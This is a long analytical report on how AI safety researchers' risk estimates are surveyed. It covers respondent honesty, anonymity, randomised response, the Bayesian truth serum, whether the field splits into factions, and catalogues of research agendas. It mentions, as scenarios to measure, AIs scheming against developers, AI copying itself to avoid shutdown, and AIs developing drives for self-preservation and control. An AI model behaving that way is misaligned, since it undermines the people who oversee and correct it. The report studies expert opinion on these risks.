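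One commenter defended asking for the probability of an AI *takeover*, which is a more specific event. Anyone trying to prevent a takeover needs a rough idea of how likely it is under different conditions, such as AIs scheming against their developers or the leading company having a three-year head start. Another commenter pointed out that numbers are clear and can be used to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes Yudkowsky's 2008 advice that "Numbers should come from numbers", meaning that people shouldn't produce probabilities by methods that aren't numerical. But declining to give a number doesn't make a belief less vague, since "I'm quite worried" could mean 5% or 80%.

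These replies are a better reason to ask more specific questions than to ask for p(doom). A survey could ask separately for the chance of takeover and the chance of extinction if a takeover happens, then ask for both again assuming governments slow AI down. In 2020, Clarke and colleagues similarly asked how much higher the risk would be if their own community did no further safety work.

Even a crude p(doom) estimate can separate people who disagree completely. The host of a debate series on AI risk says that more than a third of his guests don't accept that the chance of imminent extinction from superintelligence is between 10% and 90%. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark gave more than 90% and the policy writer Dean Ball less than 0.1%, which the host thinks explained most of their disagreement about policy. But he concedes that if everyone were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30%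 or 70% would be a waste of time. The middle half of the summit's answers ran from 14% to 50%, so by his standard p(doom) distinguishes safety researchers from sceptics much better than it distinguishes safety researchers from one another.

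## Do respondents say what they think?

Nobody has measured how honestly AI safety researchers answer surveys. One respondent to the 2020 survey described feeling inclined to give lower numbers than they believed, but comparisons between anonymous and public estimates have produced conflicting results. Statisticians have methods that would give better evidence, but no survey of the field appears to have used them.

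### Reasons to shade an answer

Respondents can slant their probability estimates without lying. Geoffrey Hinton, quoted by Axios, calls such estimates a "gut feeling". Someone whose gut feeling is anywhere from 10% to 40% can honestly give either figure, and may choose based on who will read it.

| Motive | Likely effect on a stated risk estimate |
|---|---|
| Protecting an AI company's reputation | Lower |
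| Making an AI company's products sound powerful | Higher |
| Keeping to an exit agreement | Less criticism of the company, perhaps no change in the estimate |
| Winning a grant | Closer to the funder's view |
| Looking sensible to colleagues | Closer to what colleagues seem to think |
| Winning support for regulation | Higher |
| Avoiding panic or a race to build AGI | Lower |
| Pleasing the person who runs the survey | Closer to that person's view |

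Working at an AI company could lead people to overstate their fears or to understate them. SMARTmania reports that when Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was asked whether the labs' warnings are marketing, she invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, thinks people at the labs understate their fears. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He was describing on-the-record statements, though, so the same people might be more candid in an anonymous survey. Frightened colleagues may also have been the most likely to confide in him.

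The clearest financial pressure was on people who left OpenAI. In 2024 the press reported that the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to disparage it, and that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, risking shares that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth at the time. After the reports, OpenAI said it wouldn't enforce the terms.

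An agreement not to criticise OpenAI doesn't stop anyone from putting p(doom) at 60%, but a person with $2 million at stake might not want to risk an answer that could count as criticism. Bensinger's 2021 survey went to people who had recently left the company, and any who had signed such an agreement would have had this reason for caution.

Current employees can lose their jobs. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, and thezvi complained in *AI #190* that the company hadn't explained why. The dismissals may have had nothing to do with the researchers' opinions, but colleagues who don't know the reason may still become more careful about what they say.

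There is hardly any evidence about whether funders influence respondents' answers. Someone who wants a grant for safety research has a motive to describe the risk as large enough to matter but not so large that the work is hopeless. A commenter who compared Bensinger's results with other estimates acknowledged a similar motive, because higher estimates make their own work on AI seem more important. Everyone eligible for AE Studio's donations depended on a grant, but its survey was anonymous, so a funder couldn't have rewarded or punished anyone for their answers.

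The evidence about the influence of peers is better, though it comes from only a few people. In the discussion under *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, someone who had taken the 2020 survey recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things they expected reputable effective altruists to put at 10%. They gave their real figures anyway, but hadn't always managed to in conversation. After two conversations with people they expected to be put off by high numbers, they noticed that they had unintentionally given unusually low probabilities for transformative AI within ten years.

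Another reader predicted a median of 10% on Bensinger's research question. Their own answer was 20%, which was also the actual median. Both people expected colleagues to give lower numbers than their own. If many researchers expect this and lower their answers to fit in, the published average will be too low and will seem to confirm their expectation.

Bensinger thinks people sound like sober scientists when they call a danger unlikely but worth attention, and like prophets of doom when they call it likely. He believes the same pressure led many scientists to understate the risk of COVID in early 2020. But at MIRI or at a summit on existential risk, people might instead be embarrassed to give a low estimate. Accounts of people raising an estimate to fit in are harder to find, perhaps because fewer people do it or because people are less willing to admit it.

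He also thought pessimists might keep quiet for fear of causing a panic, which could encourage companies to race or governments to pass badly designed rules. A campaigner for regulation has a motive to exaggerate the risk instead. But exaggerating in a survey has little effect unless many people do it. If one of the summit's 59 respondents had answered 90% instead of 30%, the mean would have risen by about one percentage point.

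Bensinger said that his known pessimism and a forum discussion some respondents had been following may have influenced their answers. Anonymity may not have reduced these influences much, because at least some respondents had let him see their names, which he removed from the spreadsheet before publishing it.

### Are anonymous estimates higher than public ones?

If fear of looking alarmist lowers public estimates, anonymous ones should be higher. Bensinger's results roughly fit this prediction. The commenter who compared them with other estimates ranked them about fourth highest of roughly 15, above the public figures of Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and the philosopher Toby Ord, but below those of Buck Shlegeris and Jaan Tallinn, a funder of AI safety work.

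But the theory doesn't explain why three earlier anonymous surveys, including the 2020 one, produced notably lower estimates than Bensinger's. Several of the public estimates also covered only the next century or only one type of catastrophe. The commenter came to suspect that something about Bensinger's survey in particular had attracted worried people or encouraged high answers.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's 2020 survey asked respondents to pick from 33 probabilities, of which 14 were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger suspected that this list made low answers seem normal. On his own form, respondents wrote their answers in an empty box. Nobody has compared the two formats on safety researchers, so the lower estimates in 2020 could come from the list, the different group of respondents, or both.

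In Bensinger's survey, the 17 people who left the employer field blank gave a mean of about 45% on the misalignment question, compared with about 37% for the 27 who named an employer, including five from MIRI. Worried people may have preferred not to be identified. But if answers varied as much as they did at the 2026 summit, chance alone would produce a gap this large about a third of the time.

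Even an honest answer can reflect other people's caution. Suppose a researcher's own reasoning leads to 60%, but respected colleagues all say 10%, so the researcher settles on 30%. If those colleagues privately believe 30% but reported a lower number, the researcher's honest answer is lower than it would have been if they had answered candidly. For *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, McLean asked interviewees to reason from their own views and avoid deferring to others. A reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking for estimates both before and after people take one another's opinions into account, and predicted that the second set would agree more closely.

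### Why removing names may not be enough

In a field this small, a few facts can identify a person. Bensinger's 117 or so recipients came from seven groups, and their work could be technical, strategic, both or neither. That makes 28 combinations of group and type of work:

117 ÷ 28 ≈ 4 people per combination

If a comment also reveals whether its author is junior, mid-career or senior, there are 84 combinations, averaging 1.4 people each. People aren't spread evenly across them, so some would contain a dozen people and others only one.

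Respondents have some protection because outsiders usually don't know who replied. Colleagues may know, and they can also learn about each other's answers from averages. MIRI's five respondents had a mean of 80%, so if one of them answered 60%, that person could work out that the other four averaged 85%.

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* also prints respondents' comments next to their exact answers. Many people in the field have written for years under their own names on the same forums, so regular readers may recognise a respondent by a turn of phrase or a favourite argument.

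| Survey | Protection for respondents | What the surveyors published |
|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues, 2020 | Could leave out their employer, as 32 of 75 did | Figures for the group |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Could leave out their employer, as 17 of 44 did | Individual answers with roles, comments and any named employer, but no names |
| AE Studio, 2024 | Anonymous form | Figures for the group and for some subgroups, such as women |
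| Summit, February 2026 | Could refuse publication | Figures and unattributed comments from the 59 who agreed |
| CaML's panel, 2026 | Voted privately | Panellists' names, group averages and some comments |

Removing identifying details after the survey protects people, but it makes them more candid only if they expected it when they answered.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* excludes people who didn't consent from the averages as well as the quotations. This respects their wishes but may distort the result, because people with unusual opinions have more reason to refuse. The summit organisers don't say how many people refused. If 20 did, and their mean risk estimate was 60%, including them would have raised the overall mean from 34% to about 41%. If their mean was 10%, it would have fallen to 28%.

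Surveyors can avoid this loss by promising to publish nothing about individuals. In its 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, the Institute for Security and Technology kept all responses confidential and released only combined figures and a few unattributed quotations. It therefore had less need to exclude anyone. But outsiders can't reanalyse the individual answers, which they could do with Bensinger's survey.

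AIWI does the most to protect respondents' anonymity in its survey of frontier lab employees. It doesn't record IP addresses or use cookies, makes every question optional, and recommends using a personal device on a private network. These precautions make it harder for an employer to trace a reply, but AIWI has to trust that respondents work at the labs.

### What named statements show

In 2026 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour and explains AI risks to the public, released video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss, according to SMARTmania. Jeffrey Ladish, the only one of the 12 from Anthropic, said he had left because AI development needs real government oversight.

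Some people speak out while working at a frontier lab. Neel Nanda, another of the 12, still works at DeepMind, and AIWI also lists him as a signatory of Right to Warn, a 2024 appeal by current and former lab employees for more freedom to raise concerns in public.

Statements like these are good evidence of what the speakers believe, especially when they give something up by speaking, but poor evidence of what everyone else believes. Suppose a lab has 500 safety staff and ten of them publicly warn of extinction. Ten is the expected number if all 500 are worried and each has a 2% chance of speaking out, but also if only 100 are worried and each of those has a 10% chance.

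Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees aren't representative. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety teams are overrepresented. It had filmed 22 interviews but had not yet published ten of them. Palisade itself broadly agrees with Coxon's warning, and its *Help keep AI under human control* describes how it helped Nate Soares of MIRI prepare for interviews about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky.

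Other speakers have made claims about their colleagues. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He is well placed to know what people around him think, but he didn't say how many of them he meant, and someone who puts the risk at 1% could agree that AI "could" kill everyone.

His post and Coxon's appeared days after Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders said that AI was speeding into a frightening, uncontrollable phase, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. Employees risk less by sounding alarmed once executives have done so. A burst of warnings can therefore mean that speaking out has become easier, even if nobody has become more worried. Some people still remain cautious. About a quarter of the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" stayed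 anonymous (see "Do views differ by employer?").

Resignations are even harder to convert into risk estimates. NDTV's list of people who left over such concerns includes Alex Turner, who quit DeepMind because he objected to its deal with the Pentagon. Turner had told McLean that he rejected the usual story of misaligned AI taking over. Coxon's complaint was partly about attitudes. He thinks the industry hasn't absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of what it is doing (Chivers, 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*).

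Private opinions can also differ from public ones without being more fearful. In an interview published by Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who conducts off-the-record interviews in Silicon Valley, described a man who thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more than humans do. Sun doesn't think this view is common at the labs. Anyone who holds it might expect humans to lose control without considering that a catastrophe, and would have an obvious reason not to say so in a survey.

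### Randomised response

Randomised response lets people answer a sensitive question without revealing their own answer, even to the surveyor. Stanley Warner proposed the original version in 1965. In a simple later version, each person privately tosses a coin and answers "yes" if it lands heads, whatever the truth is, or honestly if it lands tails. Nobody else can then tell whether a particular "yes" was an honest answer or the result of the coin landing heads.

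The surveyor can still estimate the share of the group for whom "yes" is true. On average, half of the group says "yes" because of the coin, and the true share of the other half says "yes" honestly:

observed share = 0.5 + 0.5 × true share

true share = 2 × observed share − 1

A survey could use this method to ask safety researchers whether they have ever publicly given a lower risk estimate than they believed. If about 65% of 59 participants said "yes", the estimated share who had done so would be 2 × 65% − 100% = 30%.

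The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. The observed 65% has a margin of error of about 12 points, and doubling the share also doubles the margin, to about 24 points. The true figure could easily be anywhere from 6% to 54%. If all 59 respondents had honestly answered a direct question and 30% had said "yes", the margin would have been about 12 points. Matching that with coin tosses would take about 256 people, more than any of the field's main surveys has reached. The method is too imprecise to be useful for a single employer with five respondents.

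The coin also protects only people who say "yes", because anyone who says "no" must have tossed tails and answered honestly. This is fine if "no" is the harmless answer, but on a question such as "Is your p(doom) above 50%?", some researchers might be embarrassed by "yes" and others by "no". A die can protect both groups if people say "yes" when they roll a one, "no" when they roll a six, and the truth otherwise. With 59 people and a true share of 30%, the margin of error would be about 18 points. This is smaller than the coin's because two-thirds of the group answer honestly instead of half, but that also makes a "yes" stronger evidence of what the person thinks.

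Respondents also have to follow the instructions. Some people can't bring themselves to say "yes" to something embarrassing that isn't true of them. If one in ten of those who tossed heads said "no" instead, the observed share would fall from 65% to 60%, and the estimate from 30% to 20%.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Where randomised response hides people's answers, the serum rewards honesty. Everyone answers a question and also predicts what share of the group will give each answer. People then earn points if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted, plus further points for accurate predictions. The score for an answer is:

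log (actual share who gave the answer ÷ average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and a positive score means that the answer was surprisingly common.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as a clue to what others think. Suppose researchers whose p(doom) is above 50% expect 40% of the field to agree with them, while everyone else expects only 20% of the field to be that worried. A worried researcher thinks the true share is 40% and knows that less worried colleagues will guess too low, so "yes" should be surprisingly common. A less worried researcher thinks the true share is 20% and expects the worried ones to guess too high, so "no" should be surprisingly common. If each assumes that everyone else answers honestly, these are the scores they should expect for their own answer:

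| Is your p(doom) above 50%? | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth is yes | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Truth is no | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Both do best by telling the truth, and nobody has to know the correct answer, which is useful for a question that nobody can settle for decades.

AE Studio's 2024 survey collected roughly the data this method needs, because respondents rated statements for themselves and then guessed the community's view (see "Do they think alignment research is on track?"). Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought most colleagues did, so "not within five years" was a surprisingly common answer. If 60% had given that answer and everyone had predicted 40%, it would score log(60 ÷ 40), or about +0.41. But the formula needs a predicted percentage for each answer, and respondents chose one point on a five-point scale to describe the whole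 community, so someone would have to estimate the percentages from those guesses.

Applying the formula now also couldn't make the 2024 answers more honest, because the serum has to give people a reason to be truthful before they answer, and AE Studio donated the same $40 whatever an eligible respondent wrote. A future survey could tie the donation to the score. Forty dollars might make people think harder about a vague gut feeling, but it wouldn't outweigh a researcher's fear of losing a job, so the survey would still need to be anonymous.

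## Are there distinct factions or a range of views?

Nobody has shown that AI safety researchers belong to distinct factions. The surveys are too small to rule factions out, but a range of overlapping views fits most of the results at least as well as distinct factions do. The clearer divisions are between AI safety researchers and people outside the field.

A faction here is a group whose members agree with one another on several questions and disagree with other groups on those same questions. If the field has factions, survey averages can mislead, because the average of two opposed factions' answers describes neither faction's view. An argument that persuades one faction may also fail to persuade the other.

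### What each answer predicts

If researchers fall into factions, their answers to a single question should cluster, with gaps between the clusters, and a person's answer to one question should help predict their answers to others. Neither pattern is enough on its own, because answers can cluster when people favor round numbers, and answers to different questions can be correlated when researchers range smoothly from less to more worried.

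| If researchers form | Answers to one question | Links between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Factions | Bunches with gaps between them | Strong overall, but weak among members of the same faction |
| A single scale from less to more worried | A smooth spread | Present everywhere, even among people who are all fairly worried |
| A range of separate opinions | A smooth spread | Weak |

### Testing for two peaks

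The dip test, which John and Pamela Hartigan published in 1985, checks whether the answers to one question have more than one peak. It starts from a running total, which is the share of people who answered 1% or less, 2% or less, and so on up to 100%. It then finds the single-peaked curve whose running total comes closest to that of the actual answers. The largest remaining gap between the two running totals is the dip. To see whether chance could explain the dip, a computer draws thousands of samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which has no second peak, and counts how many have a dip at least as large.

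Two groups can produce a single peak in survey answers, however many people respond. If the groups are the same size and each forms a bell curve with the same spread, the combined answers have two peaks only when the group means are more than two standard deviations apart. For example, if the standard deviation within each group is 15 points, the means must differ by more than 30 points.

Small samples also produce false peaks. If 59 answers are spread over ten bands of 10 points, each band gets about six, and chance typically moves a count of six up or down by two or three. A chart of 59 people's answers will therefore often have a dip or two even if they come from a population with one smooth range of views.

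### Testing for hidden classes

A latent class model uses several questions at once. It assumes that every respondent belongs to one of a few hidden classes, and that any link between questions comes from the classes. Suppose a field has two equal classes, and 80% of one class but only 20% of the other agree with each of two statements. Overall, half of the field agrees with each statement. The share who agree with both is:

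0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 34%

If the two statements were unrelated, it would be 25%. The model uses surpluses like this one to estimate the classes. A computer guesses how each class answers, uses that guess to calculate how likely each respondent is to belong to each class, revises the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The analyst tries one class, then two, three and so on, and keeps the number of classes that fits best after a penalty for complexity.

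The model needs a lot of data. With nine statements on a five-point scale, describing one class takes 36 numbers (four shares per statement, since the fifth follows from the others). Two classes take 73 numbers, including the size of one of them, and four take 147. Field put nine such statements to 111 AI experts, so a model with four classes would have more numbers to estimate than respondents.

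*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) found four classes of respondents in a large national sample of the American public. The smallest made up 10.6% of the sample. A class of that size would be about six people at the 2026 summit, too few to distinguish from a chance grouping.

Even with enough data, a latent class model will divide a smooth scale into groups such as low, medium and high worry. Such groups come in the same order on every question, whereas the order of real types can differ between questions. In the American study, the most alarmed class was more worried about AI in general than a class of moderate sceptics, but took a less negative view of AI driving. A single scale of worry can't easily explain that reversal. None of the main surveys of safety researchers appears to have fitted a latent class model or checked whether the order of groups changes between questions.

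### Camps in the 2020 survey

The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett is a good place to look for camps within the field, because 75 researchers each divided 100% among five routes to catastrophe and an "other" option. Clarke and colleagues worked out what the answers would look like if respondents were evenly split into six camps, each certain of its own option. The mean for every option would be one-sixth, or about 17%. One-sixth of the respondents would be five-sixths above it, and the rest would be one-sixth below it, so the average distance from the mean would be:

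(1/6)(5/6) + (5/6)(1/6) ≈ 28 points

The real figure was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option, which rules out camps that are equally large and completely certain.

It doesn't rule out softer ones. The calculations that follow aren't from Clarke and colleagues. Suppose each of the six camps puts 60% on its own option and 8% on each of the other five. The mean is still about 17%, and the average distance from it is:

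(1/6)(60 − 16.7) + (5/6)(16.7 − 8) ≈ 14 points

That is in the middle of the real range. Any six equal camps that put between about 44% and 71% on their own option would produce a figure from 9 to 18 points.

Six tidy camps are harder to reconcile with the interquartile ranges. In the example, five-sixths of the respondents give any one option exactly 8%, so its interquartile range is zero. In the survey, the range was at least 15 points for every option. Members of the same camp would therefore have to disagree a lot about the options they didn't favour, which would make the camps hard to distinguish from a range of views.

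Two broader camps would fit the spread of answers better. Suppose half of the respondents give 28% to each of the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, and about 5% to each of the other options. The other half do the reverse. The average distance from the mean is then about 11 points and the interquartile range about 23, both consistent with the survey's figures.

Everyone in this example gives the three takeover scenarios a total of either 84% or 16%, but the median total in the survey was 50%. With 75 respondents, the median is one person's answer, so at least one person's total was 50%. Technical and governance researchers, the obvious candidates for two such camps, seem to have differed by only about five points per scenario.

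Individual answers would settle much of the question of whether there are distinct factions, but Clarke and colleagues published only figures for the group. Any analysis of the individual answers would have to account for each person's shares adding up to 100%. With six options, that alone pushes the average correlation between two options to about −0.2. If there were two broad camps, the three takeover scenarios would be positively correlated with one another.

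### The summit's worried minority

The second cluster of risk estimates at the February 2026 summit, at 50% or more, is much wider than the main peak. Roughly 15 people are spread from 50% to 95%, or about three for every 10 points, so they may not be a distinct faction of very worried people. Some of them probably chose 50% because it is a round number.

A single group can also have a long tail of high answers. Suppose the respondents' opinions form one bell curve on a log-odds scale, which is commonly used to analyse probabilities. If the middle half of that curve runs from 14% to 50%, as it did in the survey, about six of the 59 people would answer 70% or above. Nine did, and chance would produce nine or more about one time in ten. So there may be a few more very worried people than we would expect from a single group, but the evidence is weak.

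Respondents who put the risk above 50% would count as a faction only if they also shared views on other questions. Risk estimates were only weakly related to predicted AGI dates, and the organisers haven't published how the people above 50% answered the questions about resources.

The organisers did find a split by timelines. Respondents who thought AGI was 50% likely by 2032 or earlier leaned towards putting more resources into work on misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards putting in fewer. But the median date was 2033, so the dividing line falls where answers were most concentrated and puts people who answered 2032 in a different group from people who answered 2033.

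A steady trend would produce the same split. If support for more resources fell by 0.1 points with each later year, two groups whose average dates were seven years apart would differ by 0.7 points on the summit's scale from −2 to +2. A chart of each person's support against their date would show whether support drops suddenly around 2032 or declines gradually.

MIRI's staff are still the best candidates for a faction, because the five who named MIRI as their employer in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave estimates far above everyone else's. But he asked only two closely related questions, so his survey can't show whether they also agreed about timelines or what to do. Nobody has separately surveyed the other clusters that critics of the summit named, such as the people around Pause AI.

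### Field's two worldviews

Field claims most explicitly that opinion divides into groups. He concludes that AI experts hold one of two worldviews, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People with the tool view think future AIs will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with the agent view expect advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and think technical researchers should worry about catastrophic risks.

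His evidence is a network of correlations between five of his nine statements and a question about how soon people should build AGI. He linked items whose correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. The network shows that certain beliefs go together, but he didn't sort people into groups or test for a gap between them.

A single scale of worry would produce the same links. If each statement correlates at 0.5 with a person's overall worry, any two statements will correlate at 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5). Two equal groups would also produce a correlation of 0.25 if their mean answers were about 1.2 standard deviations apart. Groups that close would overlap too much to form two peaks in a chart of the answers, so neither the chart nor the correlations would show whether there were two groups or a single scale.

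Field also chose the five statements because they had the strongest correlations, which makes the pattern look tidier than it would with all nine. He left out the statement that some AIs may be moral patients, whose welfare matters. He reports that it had almost no correlation with the other beliefs, although someone who sees AIs as agents should be more willing to accept it than someone who sees them as tools. At least one in five respondents also held a belief from each worldview, since they thought that catastrophic risks were overstated but still deserved researchers' concern.

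Field also interprets the small effect in his reading experiment as a sign of robust, coherent worldviews. But people in the middle of a scale can resist changing their minds as much as people at the ends.

Even if the two worldviews exist, they are weak evidence about whether safety researchers form factions, because only about seven safety researchers took part. One worldview is named after the belief that future AIs will be tools without their own goals, and those seven rated that belief 2.57 on average, close to the scale's midpoint of 3.

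### Why worried and sceptical forecasters disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute started with two groups that it knew disagreed. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

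The median worried participant initially put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and ended at 20%. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they stayed so far apart, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well.

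A gap this wide can't show that opinion in general falls into two groups, because Rosenberg and colleagues picked people who disagreed. If someone picked the 11 tallest and 11 shortest people in a city, there would be a gap between them too. The project is more useful for showing which beliefs go together:

| Median forecast | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
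| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force that determines the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being because of AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics and the worried group both expected powerful AI this century, and their forecasts of severe harm over the next thousand years were only 10 percentage points apart. Much of their disagreement was about the speed of change. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents.

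The worried participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. Field cites a similar contrast that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt drew between an engineering approach, which stays close to existing systems, and a philosophical one, which involves reasoning about the limits of very advanced ones. A difference in what people accept as evidence could keep two groups disagreeing for a long time. One of the best questions the participants found for 2030 was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.5.

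People within each group still disagreed about which dangers were most likely and how likely they were. The worried group resembles the safety field much more than the sceptics do, so its internal disagreement is mild evidence against treating the field as a single bloc. Eleven people are too few to show whether the field divides into several blocs.

Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal important new evidence. Whatever the reason, people who watch the same peers will tend to change their views together, so a smooth range of views could turn into factions over time.

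*Why They Disagree* (2025) analyses arguments between "doomers" and "boomers" on the Lex Fridman Podcast. On existential risk, forecasts made up about 25% of the points on which speakers diverged but only 11% of all premises. Claims about cause and effect were also overrepresented (40% compared with 29%), but value judgements were not. If the same is true of safety researchers, they disagree mostly about matters of degree, such as how fast AI will improve, on which people can easily hold intermediate views. But *Why They Disagree* starts by sorting opinions into two sides, so it can't show that there are only two.

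Individual uncertainty also blurs the boundaries between groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about half of the variation in AI experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. If both follow bell curves, an expert in the middle of the group would find about two-thirds of colleagues' best guesses within one standard deviation of their own best guess. Most of these experts don't work on safety, but safety researchers who are similarly unsure would be hard to sort into factions.

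### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for a divide in who works together rather than in what people believe. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about AI safety or AI ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labelled each paper as safety, ethics or mixed based on its keywords, then labelled authors based on their papers.

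Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations are between people in the same community. If authors chose their partners at random, the figure would be about 50%, so the divide is real. But the 83.1% doesn't seem to account for authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. The separate figures are 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and they combine to give exactly 83.1% if the network contains no mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller therefore appear to have either left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side.

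The labeling method also creates part of the separation. Each person's label comes from their papers, so two people who have only ever published together must get the same label. Links between *papers* that share an author don't have this problem, and only 71.2% of those stay within one community.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that contact between the communities depends on a few well-connected researchers, but most of the concentration they found would exist without any divide. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers, compared with 52.9% when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled at random. Their evidence that the communities are far apart is more convincing. Chains of up to five links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

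Most surveys of safety researchers leave out AI ethics researchers, so this divide is between the people surveyed and people who weren't, not among the respondents. Applying the same method to safety papers alone could identify groups of people who work together, but they don't necessarily agree. For example, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated Yudkowsky's arguments in 2022, and they were split on whether the world could cooperate to avoid building AGI.

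## Who works on which research agenda?

Most published technical AI safety research is about existing models. In the largest catalogue of the field, which covers the year to 30 November 2025, about 79% of the papers and posts listed by research agenda are about training or supervising current models, studying their internals, or testing them. About 8% are theory.

A research agenda is a line of research with a stated problem, an approach and people pursuing it. A landscape review catalogues agendas, mostly from papers, websites and correspondence, and sometimes estimates how many people work on each. It can include people who would never answer a questionnaire, and it records what they did instead of what they say they believe. But it can't show why they did it. Someone might study interpretability because it seems the most promising approach or because that was the job on offer, and the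 catalogue would look the same either way. (For how researchers rank the agendas, see "Do they think alignment research is on track?".)

### From donor guides to catalogues

From 2016 to 2021 a pseudonymous writer called Larks published an annual review of alignment papers that also compared charities for donors. In 2022 Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland instead went through the field largely by organisation in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, with a table of each group's problem, approach and size. They estimated that one new team had about four to six people and that Truthful AI had about ten on one project. Estimates for groups this small are probably close, because anyone who knows the team can name its members.

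Gavin Leech and colleagues began the "Shallow review" series in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*. They argued that people need to know how a field currently divides its resources before they can improve that division, and that most existing maps were too old to help. Leech thought the active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered the field.

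The reviews are "shallow" because the compilers aren't specialists in most of the topics and don't spend long on each. They spent about an hour per entry on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and about two hours per entry on the latest edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The 2025 edition covers 74 agendas, so its entries took about 150 hours in total, roughly a month's work for one person. Coefficient Giving, which also funds many of those agendas, paid for the edition.

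### How the compilers find and group agendas

For the 2025 edition, Arb Research gathered more than 3,000 links from several sources:

- arXiv papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- all posts on the Alignment Forum, and LessWrong posts about AI
- conference pages, and a year of browsing Twitter

A language model discarded links that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the rest. The compilers then went through the remaining links by hand and reclassified them. The review included between 700 and 800 links.

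The compilers used no strict test for what counts as an agenda. They grouped work that had similar methods, similar aims, or the same leaders and collaborators. Some agendas are well organised, such as Anthropic's work on circuits (the parts of a model that carry out a particular computation). Others have no leader, and the people involved may not think of themselves as part of an agenda. The compilers also tried having an AI system revise the categories to fit the papers, but were unimpressed by the results.

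Arb Research had ten friends in AI safety review a draft of about 80 pages, then asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew best. It doesn't say how many did. It thanks Neel Nanda, Vanessa Kosoy and John Wentworth, among others, for their help, and all three appear in the review as researchers. They know their own agendas well enough to spot mistakes, but they also have an interest in how the review describes them.

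*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* was published with some citation errors. Someone from AE Studio commented that all three papers listed for the company had the right links but invented titles. A listed critique of its work didn't exist, and its web address was an obvious placeholder. Arb Research has since corrected the entry. The commenter wondered how many other entries had the same problem, and at least one other has a similar error. The review credits a paper called *Inoculation Prompting* to Nevan Wichers and colleagues in one entry, and a paper with the same title and subtitle to Said Boulite and colleagues in another. Errors like these hardly affect the review's account of which agendas exist, but they are a reason to check the original paper before citing it.

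### One entry in detail

*Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) is a typical short entry. The agenda is to have a weaker AI model supervise a stronger one, to imitate how people would supervise an AI more capable than themselves.

| Field | What the entry records |
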